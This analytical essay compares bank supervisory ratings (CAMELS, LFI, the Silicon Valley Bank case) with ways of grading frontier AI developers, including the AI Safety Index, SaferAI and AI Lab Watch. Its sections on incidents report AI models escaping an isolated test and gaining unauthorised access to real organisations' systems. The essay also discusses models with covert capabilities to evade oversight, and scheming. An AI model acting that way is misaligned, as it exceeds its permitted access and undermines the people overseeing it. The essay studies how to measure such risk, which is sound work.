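Research on CAMELS and similar ratings mostly examines whether supervisors know things that outsiders do not, and at least some of the time they do. In the 2025 paper that the FFIEC cited on ratings and bank failure, Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner found that supervisors had anticipated most of the American failures studied.

A paper by Allen Berger, Sally Davies and Mark Flannery, first circulated in 1998, is less favorable to supervisors' ratings. It compared supervisors' assessments of large holding companies with bond ratings and share prices. Supervisors and bond-rating agencies each had some information the other lacked. But supervisors' assessments generally predicted changes in a company's performance less well than the markets did, except perhaps when examiners had inspected the company recently. Kress lists this paper among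 the evidence that ratings are highly predictive, which is a generous reading. The result about recent inspections is a good argument for updating ratings often.

Two other papers that Kress cites concern only the management component. Drew Dahl and Daniel Coster, at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and Lewis Gaul and Jonathan Jones, at the OCC, found that management ratings help predict banks' later performance. According to Kress, these ratings predict it better than purely financial measures do. This weakens the case for abolishing the management component, but it does not show that supervisors also need a composite.

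None of these findings isolates what the composite adds to its components. To measure that, a researcher could fit two models of bank failure:

- failure within three years, predicted from the six component ratings;
- failure within three years, predicted from the six component ratings and the composite.

Both models would need a separate term for each grade, because the distances between grades are unknown. If the model with the composite made better predictions for banks not used to fit it, the examiners' overall judgment would contain information that is not in the six ratings. The most useful cases would be banks like the one with a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else, because some of them get a composite of 2 and others a 3.

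The result would still need careful interpretation. A composite of 3 brings a bank more attention from its supervisor and more restrictions. These may keep the bank from failing, which would make the composite look like a poor predictor. Only the agencies can run the test, because the ratings are confidential, and the FFIEC reported no such result when it proposed its changes in 2026.

Ratings also have uses other than prediction. A composite with no additional predictive value could still trigger the legal restrictions that Bergin and Stiroh describe, because applying them requires a single answer. Managers learn what is wrong mostly from the components.

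### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank is a useful test because supervisors rated the same business under both structures. The bank had CAMELS ratings, and its holding company, SVB Financial Group, had LFI grades.

Much of the bank's money came from technology companies and their investors, who could withdraw it at any time. Most of their deposits were above the deposit insurance limit. The bank invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. This did no immediate harm as long as the bank could hold the bonds until they matured, but if depositors wanted their money back, it would have to sell them at a loss.

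The bank was also badly run. Steven Rothstein (2025), in *Ceres Response to Proposed Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System*, notes that it had no chief risk officer for eight months while pressure was building. According to Ledig, the Federal Reserve concluded in its April 2023 review that the failure was directly tied to the board and senior managers, who had not built controls to match the bank's rapid growth.

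The ratings changed late. Kress dates the holding company's failing grade for governance to May 2022, while Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) lists its three grades as of August. Barr told Congress in March 2023 that examiners issued three findings about the board, risk management and internal audit in May 2022 and lowered the ratings that summer, which probably explains the difference.

| Date | The bank, under CAMELS | The holding company, under the LFI system |
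|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Management lowered to 3 | Capital: Broadly Meets Expectations. Liquidity: Conditionally Meets Expectations. Governance and controls: Deficient-1 |
| November 2022 | Finding on interest-rate risk; examiners plan to lower the related rating | Same three grades |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails before the downgrade is final | Same three grades |

Silicon Valley Bank's composite cannot have been worse than 3 at the end of 2022. The banks on the FDIC's list of problem banks, those with a composite of 4 or 5, then had about $47 billion in total assets. Silicon Valley Bank alone had more than $200 billion, so it was not on the list. By definition, a composite of 3 means that failure appears unlikely. About ten weeks into 2023, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day, and the bank collapsed.

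The LFI grades did better in one respect, because they showed that governance was the failing area, and under the old rule good grades elsewhere could not offset it. But capital had the top grade and liquidity had a conditional pass, so a reader would have seen little sign of a run. Under both structures, supervisors identified the bad managers but underrated the danger those managers had created.

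This counts against the claim that examiners who set a composite will notice how weaknesses combine. The bank's deposits could be withdrawn at once and its bonds had lost value, a well-known combination of weaknesses that a good composite should have reflected. Examiners knew about part of the problem, having noted deficiencies in the bank's management of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they were slow to issue formal findings and lower its ratings. A composite based on the same slow process would also be late, however well it weighed the components.

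The case also counts against a claim that several bank lobbyists make. Edgens argues that strong capital and liquidity are good evidence that a firm is well managed, and the Financial Services Forum wants a strong presumption against a Deficient-2 for governance at any firm that passes on capital and liquidity. SVB Financial Group passed on both, so the presumption would have protected its governance grade until the day the bank failed.

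One commenter, whom the Federal Reserve quotes without naming, argued instead that supervisors had spent their time on many immaterial management problems and missed the material ones in capital and liquidity. The grades are consistent with that view, but immaterial and material problems are hard to separate at this bank. A missing risk officer may look like a procedural matter, but the vacancy can affect decisions about whether to keep buying long-term bonds.

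## Whether the risks of an AI developer can be combined into one grade

Anyone who wanted to rate a frontier AI developer the way examiners rate a bank would first have to choose the components. A reasonable list has five:

- misuse: how well the developer stops people from using its models to do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon;
- misaligned behaviour: how likely the models are to act against the intentions of the people they work for;
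- security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone who copies them can use to run it;
- internal governance: who can delay a release, and who checks what managers claim about safety;
- incident response: how quickly the developer notices that something has gone wrong, stops it and tells those affected.

The main objection to giving an AI developer a composite rating is that the areas a supervisor would rate are too different to combine into one grade. If so, the supervisor should give only component ratings. But the objection rests on several separate premises, and some of them are equally true of banks, which have had a composite rating since 1979.

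### Harms without a common unit

All six CAMELS components relate to one event, the bank's failure, and the FDIC can state the cost of a failure in dollars. Harms from AI have no such common measure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on how severe the harm from various risks might be over five years. The survey covered ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. The researchers described the levels of severity in detail so that the experts would use them in the same way, but conceded that comparing one area with another takes difficult judgments, such as how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression.

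Bank supervisors avoid this problem partly because they chose to make the composite mainly a grade for soundness. If a bank harms its customers by cheating them but doesn't endanger its own finances, examiners can still record that under management. A supervisor of AI developers could similarly rate only the danger of a catastrophe, defined in advance as, say, an event that kills more than a thousand people.

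Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took roughly this course in August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from the automation of AI research, and from chemical and biological weapons. A narrow definition excludes other serious harms. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary, Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic had left cyberattacks out of the core threats.

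### No record of failures

The FDIC could weight the CAMELS components in its insurance formula because it had a record of bank failures to fit a model to. No frontier AI developer has caused a catastrophe from which anyone could estimate similar weights. For harms with no historical data, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends expert elicitation, in which specialists estimate the probabilities. It also warns that specialists may overestimate the probability of failures like a recent, much-discussed one.

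Smaller failures have begun to accumulate. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts from its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which it published on 30 July, reported three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found this case in August, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

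These incidents are a poor basis for setting weights. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, after a misconfiguration connected the tests to the internet, so they are closer to one observation than to four. A rater who graded Anthropic in the spring of 2026 also would not have known about the January case, because Anthropic did not know about it then.

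Large banks rarely fail, so their record of failures is thin too, but the Federal Reserve still combines their grades. Without such a record, a supervisor cannot estimate whether one component deserves 25% of the weight and another 10%. But examiners can still set a composite by judgment, and a worst-component rule needs no weights.

### When one weakness cancels a strength

Many safeguards against misuse, such as classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), work only on the developer's own servers. Someone who steals the model's weights can run it elsewhere without classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing such requests.

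Let *s* be the chance that a thief gets the weights within a year. Let *m* be the chance of catastrophic misuse with the safeguards in place, and *u* the chance without them. The overall chance of catastrophic misuse is then

(1 − *s*)*m* + *su*.

Suppose *m* is 0.1% and *u* is 5%. If *s* is 2%, the overall chance is about 0.2%, and theft accounts for half of it. If *s* is 20%, the overall chance is about 1.1%, and perfect safeguards on the developer's own servers would reduce it only to 1%. A weighted average of a misuse grade and a security grade would give the developer the same credit for its safeguards in both cases.

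Poor governance can have a similar effect from inside the company, for example if a manager switches off a safeguard to meet a launch date.

This premise is sound, but it argues only against letting a good grade in one area offset a bad grade in another, not against other ways of combining grades. Banks have the same problem, which is why the CAMELS definitions limit how much better the composite rating can be than the worst component rating. The formula for stolen weights is itself an aggregation rule that handles the interaction correctly.

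### Capability, safeguards and the age of a grade

The danger from a model depends on what it can do and what its developer does to contain it. Similarly, examiners judge a bank's capital against the riskiness of its business. But a bank's business usually changes slowly, and its accounts show much of the change in dollars.

An AI developer may have a much more capable model within months, and safeguards that suit this year's model may be inadequate for the next one. The difference in capability would not appear on a balance sheet. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI evaluation organisation METR, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

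Grades for AI developers go out of date quickly. Anthropic's August report described the risk from its models as of 15 July, and Mowshowitz said that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

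Other grades are wrong when a company issues them. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk after it discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Its best task-based tests for automated research had also saturated, meaning that the models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress.

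Bank ratings can also become outdated, as those of Silicon Valley Bank's holding company did. A supervisor of AI developers would have to update its grades more than once a year, whether it used component ratings or a composite. A composite has the added problem that it may combine a security grade from last month with a misuse grade that predates the latest model.

### Adding up the routes to catastrophe

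The best reply to the objection is that probability theory already supplies a way to combine such risks. Suppose a rater knew, for each of five independent routes to catastrophe, the probability *p* that it would lead to one within a year. The developer gets through the year safely only if none of the routes does, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅).

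One hypothetical developer, the even one, has five routes at 1% each. Another, the lopsided one, has one route at 5% and four at 0.1% each.

Even: 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%  
Lopsided: 1 − 0.95 × 0.999⁴ ≈ 5.4%

Each total is a composite that uses no weights and does not average ordinal grades. It also measures overall danger better than the worst route alone, which would make the lopsided developer look five times as dangerous as the even one.

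The two totals are close, but the developers need different remedies. The lopsided developer's total falls to 2.9% if it halves its largest risk, while the even developer's total falls only to 4.4% if it halves one of its risks. Directors would therefore need the separate probabilities as well as the total, just as a bank's directors need the component ratings.

A rater could not simply put the five areas into this formula, because only two of them, misuse and misaligned behaviour, are routes to catastrophe. Theft of the weights matters mostly because it makes misuse more likely, while governance and incident response raise or lower the probability and the harm on every route. The rater would have to work out the size of these effects before using the formula.

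The routes are unlikely to be independent either, but however they are connected, the total cannot be lower than the largest single probability or higher than the sum of all five. The even developer's total must therefore lie between 1% and 5%, and the lopsided developer's between 5% and 5.4%, so the lopsided developer is at least as dangerous. For other pairs of developers, these limits may be too wide to show which is more dangerous. Statisticians can then model the connections with copulas, functions that describe how several uncertain quantities vary together, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* cautions that the right one can be difficult to select.

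Errors in the probabilities themselves do far more damage. If all five of the even developer's 1% estimates may be ten times too high or ten times too low, its total could be anything from

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5% to 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The highest figure is about 80 times the lowest, whereas not knowing how the routes are connected gives at most a fivefold range. The main difficulty is therefore measuring the risk from each route, and a supervisor would still face it without a composite rating. A rater who cannot tell whether the risk from a route is 0.1% or 10% cannot give a reliable component rating for that route either.

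### What quantitative estimates supply so far

Recent research on AI-assisted cyberattacks has produced figures fairly close to those that such a calculation needs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the expected worldwide harm in a year from each of several scenarios, with a distribution to show the uncertainty. Expected harms are easier to combine than probabilities, because a rater can add them even if the scenarios are connected, as long as the scenarios use the same unit of harm and do not count the same losses twice.

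The inputs to the calculation are much less reliable than the calculation itself. Tests of a model's abilities are an imperfect measure of what a criminal could do with it, so the researchers relied on expert judgment to estimate this from the test results. Suitable experts were scarce, and human experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other scenarios, the researchers had language models play the part of the experts. The researchers also thought that decision-makers might prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, which an average does not show. That probability would matter a good deal to a supervisor who worries mainly about a rare catastrophe.

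Anthropic used a formula of its own for misalignment. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic divides the main part of the risk into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents,

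and the three results add up to the total. Mowshowitz accepts this as an accounting identity but sees no way to measure the terms. Anthropic mostly describes them in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely", which nobody can multiply. Its claims implied that this part of the risk was very low, but Anthropic graded it low out of caution because it had become less certain. A bank examiner who sets a composite makes the same kind of judgment.

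Many of Anthropic's claims also depend on a single one, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. Suppose the claim has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, each of five routes has a probability of 0.1%, and if it is false, each has a probability of 10%. The total is then

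0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 41% ≈ 4.5%.

This is close to the even developer's 4.9%, but the situation is different in a way that the single figure doesn't show. The danger is either about 0.5% or about 41%, depending on whether the claim is true, and a supervisor's most urgent task would be to find that out.

More access does not necessarily resolve such doubts. Anthropic gave METR extensive unpublished data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months,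 and that companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can judge the verdict for themselves. A supervisor who published only a grade, whether composite or component, would not meet that standard.

### METR's review of a "low" risk

Anthropic's grade for misalignment shows how much a one-word grade can leave out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that grade for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended.

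The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. A rater who wanted to keep their findings apart would have to record something like this:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| How high is the risk now? | Low |
| What mainly keeps it low? | Limited capabilities |
| How strong is the monitoring? | Weaker than the public evidence suggested |
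| Does the report rule out misalignment? | No, it falls far short |
| Would Anthropic's methods detect a higher risk? | The reviewers were not confident that they would |

A single "low" answers only the question in the top row. The reason for the grade matters because it affects what will happen when the developer trains a better model. Suppose one developer's models have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing stops them, and its safeguards would stop half of such events. Another developer's models have a 10% chance, and its safeguards would stop 99%. The risks are

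0.2% × 0.5 = 0.1% and  
10% × 0.01 = 0.1%,

so both developers deserve the same grade. If the one with weaker safeguards now trains a model as dangerous as its rival's and changes nothing else, its risk rises to 10% × 0.5 = 5%, or 50 times what it was. On METR's account, Anthropic in July 2026 resembled the developer with weaker safeguards more than its rival, because limited capabilities were doing most of the work.

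A bank's component ratings would give at least some sign of such a problem. If a bank has poor controls but has not yet made many risky loans, examiners can give it a good grade for asset quality and a bad one for management. An AI developer's ratings might not, since none of the five areas is capability. A supervisor could rate every component, leave out the composite, and still not record the main reason the risk was low. METR's progress report for June 2026 (METR (2026)) considers what AI agents are capable of separately from whether they would attempt something harmful.

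The grade also changed little while the evidence behind it changed a lot. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the misalignment risk from Anthropic's models in the summer of 2025 as very low but not fully negligible. A year later the grade was low, one step worse. Between the two assessments, Claude models broke into four organisations' systems, and Anthropic overlooked the earliest case for months.

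Reviewers can also agree with a grade without agreeing with the evidence given for it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models that automate research. METR accepted the grade, but said that it would probably have rejected the claim on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Evidence from outside the report persuaded METR, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field of research. In October it accepted "low" for misalignment mainly because the models were not capable enough, and in November it accepted "low" for automated research while suspecting that the models had passed a warning threshold. A list of grades would show all three reviews only as agreement with Anthropic.

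## How existing ratings of AI developers combine their grades

Private groups already publish grades for AI developers. Most give an overall grade, so they have had to choose a rule for combining their grades. OpenAI also rates its own models to decide which safeguards they need.

### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies from A+ to F. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and how well it protects whistleblowers. They used public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered.

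Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains. Each expert graded the domains closest to their field and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute turned the letters into numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A- and so on down to 0 for an F), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain grades with equal weight. The experts use judgment to grade a domain, much as bank examiners do to rate a component. But the institute calculates the overall grade by formula, whereas CAMELS examiners also use judgment to set the composite rating.

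| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
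| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

Existential safety means a company's preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. It is the industry's weakest domain, but a company can make up for a low grade in it with higher grades in other domains. For example, Anthropic's B+ for sharing information offsets its D+ for existential safety at a fixed rate. The offsetting does less harm here than it could, because none of the nine results would change under a limit like the one in CAMELS, with the overall grade at most one letter better than the worst component.

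An average can also hide a single serious complaint. Military use is one of nine indicators under current harms, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If the experts had weighted the indicators equally, military use would have counted for about 2% of that score. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed out that the top-ranked company, Anthropic, was also the one whose military work the panel criticised, including a reported link to an air strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but that such a use would not have crossed its red lines because a human made the final decision.

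Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud, although they have the same letter in five domains and Alibaba has the better one in the sixth, governance, with a D- to Z.ai's F. Rounding seems to explain this. The table gives OpenAI a C for a score of 2.28, when a C+ is worth 2.3, so the institute apparently rounds down. (Its text elsewhere gives OpenAI a C+.) If so, an F can stand for any score below 0.7, and Z.ai must have scored higher than Alibaba within some of the letters they share. Averaging the printed letters gives 0.68 for Alibaba and 0.57 for Z.ai, which reverses their order.

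Unlike bank supervisors, the Future of Life Institute publishes its grades. It wants to create reputational pressure on companies that might otherwise put profit before safety, and a single overall grade, such as a C+, fits into a headline more easily than six separate grades.

### SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, grades what companies promise in writing. Many developers have published a safety framework, which describes how the company will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

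The researchers gave each framework one of seven marks on each criterion: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. They took weighted averages of these marks to score each of four dimensions, then averaged the four scores equally. For a few criteria, they used the higher of two marks instead of averaging them, so a company that promises little testing of its own can still get full marks if it commits to robust testing by outsiders. This is reasonable where either kind of testing would be enough.

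Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. They also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best provision among the twelve on each criterion. These figures are getting old, because Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and, according to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ranking in July.

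AI Lab Watch (2025) was written by one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who used public information to score seven companies in seven categories. Stein-Perlman weighted each category by its importance for safety and by how informative its criteria were. The weights ranged from 6% for planning to 27% for risk assessment. The scores date from July 2025, and Stein-Perlman described both scores and weights as "largely judgment calls".

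Other schemes grade products rather than companies. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, launched scorecards for individual models so that businesses could decide which ones to approve. A supervisor cannot learn from a model's grade who in the company can delay the release of the next model.

Anthropic comes first in all three company ratings, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the raters made their own judgments partly about the same material. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence. In another domain, it used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research.

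### One set of scores under three rules

AI Lab Watch is the best of the three for testing aggregation rules, because the other two already give their components equal weight. The table shows AI Lab Watch's published scores in per cent, and its last two rows give the results under equal weights and under the worst-component rule. "Scheming" means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims while working against them.

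| Category (weight) | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (27%) | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preventing scheming (21%) | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research (14%) | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Preventing misuse (12%) | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing for extreme security (12%) | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
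| Sharing information on risks (8%) | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning (6%) | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Published weights** | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Equal weights** | 25.6 | 20.1 | 15.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| **Worst component** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Meta ranks above xAI in the published table only because Stein-Perlman thought safety research mattered more than sharing information. With equal weights, the two companies would tie. They have identical scores in five categories, and Meta has a 28 for safety research and a 0 for sharing information, while xAI has the reverse.

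The order of the top three is much less sensitive to the weights. Google DeepMind scores higher than Anthropic in three categories, and its biggest lead is in planning. Even so, it overtakes Anthropic only if the weight on planning rises from 6% to about 39% and the other weights shrink in proportion. Someone who disagrees with Stein-Perlman about the weights would probably still put Anthropic first.

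Under the worst-component rule, however, Google DeepMind overtakes Anthropic for first place. The difference between a 3 and a 4 is too small to mean much when the scores are judgment calls. The other five companies all score 0, so OpenAI, with a published average of 17%, ties with DeepSeek, which has 1%.

The rankings in the other two ratings also change when only the worst grade counts. In SaferAI's scores, Anthropic and OpenAI swap places because Anthropic's worst dimension is 21% and OpenAI's is 28%. xAI falls from joint eighth to joint last because it scores only 5% for risk treatment, which covers the safeguards a company promises to use. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI tie on a D+, Google DeepMind follows with a D, and the other six companies get an F. Anthropic leads every average, where its strengths can offset its weaknesses, but it never leads alone when only the worst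 grade counts.

Ranking companies by their worst component works only if a score means the same thing in every component, and these scores probably don't. No company in AI Lab Watch scored more than 5% for extreme security, which Stein-Perlman defined as readiness to protect a model's weights from the most capable spy agencies. In SaferAI's ratings, no company scored more than 28% for risk analysis. A rater who takes the lowest score will often just pick the category with the most demanding standard.

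### OpenAI's ratings of its own models

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI rated a model's risk in several categories as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) notes that the company pledged not to release a model whose risk was above medium. This seems to mean that one category above medium was enough to stop a release, which would make it a worst-component rule.

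The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the low and medium risk levels and kept only High and Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The levels now describe what a model can do, and OpenAI decides separately whether its safeguards are good enough. The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Less well understood dangers, such as a model that hides its abilities, became research categories, for which OpenAI is still developing tests.

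OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety will increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models become more capable. According to The Decoder, the company now publishes separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Readers can therefore see whether limited capabilities or safeguards keep the risk low, which Anthropic's one-word grade for misalignment did not show.

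The disadvantage is that the judgment of OpenAI's managers has replaced a fixed limit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new structure as more sensible but not much of a commitment, since it did not say how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not rise. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on these decisions.

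The choice of categories matters as much as the rule for combining them. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework therefore covers only threats that somebody has already named and can measure. In 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as one of the critical risks. Under a worst-component rule, dropping a category can only improve a model's result or leave it unchanged, so a developer that rates itself has a reason to keep the list short.

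In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a model called Astra had come close to the Critical level for cybersecurity and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach that level. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared to release it with stronger safeguards. Astra's rating is not comparable to a "critical" rating under the 2023 version, which would have ruled out release, because the 2026 rating describes the model's abilities and the 2023 rating described the risk that remained after safeguards.

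A rating that governs release also gives little information about a model still in the laboratory. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time. In November OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal use and release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026). They include training models without an internet connection and a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

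### Criticisms and the raters' replies

The most obvious weakness of the outside ratings is that companies decide what the raters see. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. In 2026, xAI left the institute's survey unanswered for the first time since the index began, and its grade fell from a D to an F. Reviewers also criticised its conduct, including reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children, so the missing answers may explain only part of the fall.

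Stelling and colleagues have a partial answer. They grade only published commitments, and they argue that companies ought to publish the practices on the researchers' list. A low score means either that the company's risk management is inadequate or that it has failed to write down what it does, and outsiders cannot hold it to an unwritten promise. This is a good defence of the score as a measure of accountability, but it doesn't show that a company with a higher score is safer, and the researchers don't claim it does.

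The difference affects the rankings. Meta scored 21% in SaferAI's ratings and Google DeepMind 20%. Google DeepMind led Meta by 21% to 5% in AI Lab Watch, and it is also well ahead in the AI Safety Index. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta made firmer commitments in its framework on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases that left it free to decide later. AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index also gave credit for things like published safety research, which Google DeepMind had more of.

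Critics of AI Lab Watch objected to its numerical scores. In the discussion under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that announced the scorecard, one reader called it silly to give a score based on guesswork and asked what 100% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman was also unhappy with the numbers and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. But he told another reader with a similar complaint that the numbers were much better than nothing, and a designer of the site added that without them readers would face a huge amount of prose. It is still fair to ask what 37% means. SaferAI's scores are easier to interpret because each of the seven marks on its scale has a written definition, though its researchers admit that reasonable people could disagree about the boundary between a 25 and a 50.

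#### Disagreement among reviewers

The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far they disagreed, though the written comments show that they sometimes did. On governance, some experts found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. A C from every expert could produce the same average as a mix of As and Fs, but readers would have reason to be much more careful with the average of the mixed grades.

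Small disagreements can also change the ranking. Suppose that five experts graded a domain and one of them gave a company a C instead of a C+. The company's overall score would fall by

0.3 / (5 × 6) = 0.01,

which is the whole distance between Z.ai and Alibaba. The bottom of the scale is more sensitive still, because the step from a D- to an F is worth 0.7, more than twice as much as the step from a D to a D-.

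The institute acknowledges that giving experts discretion makes it harder to keep their grades consistent. It could publish the range of grades experts gave in each domain, without naming the experts, so that readers know which differences between companies to take seriously.

#### Improving what the raters score

Companies may respond to a rating by improving whatever is easiest to improve. The Future of Life Institute lists ways each company could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of these, such as an independent audit, would be real improvements. Others are easier, such as filling in the institute's survey, which is one indicator. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could oppose that prohibition for defensible reasons and still manage its risks well. Axios'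 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute is itself an advocate in this debate.

SaferAI's scores are open to the same problem, because its researchers check that a commitment exists without judging its quality. A company that sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities gets credit even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. The company may also fail to keep its commitment. xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model's evaluations, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. An early draft of the framework also contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cybersecurity.

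California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could push companies to keep their commitments or to write vaguer ones. SaferAI marks down vague language, so a company has to choose between a good score and a low legal risk.

### What a supervisor could see

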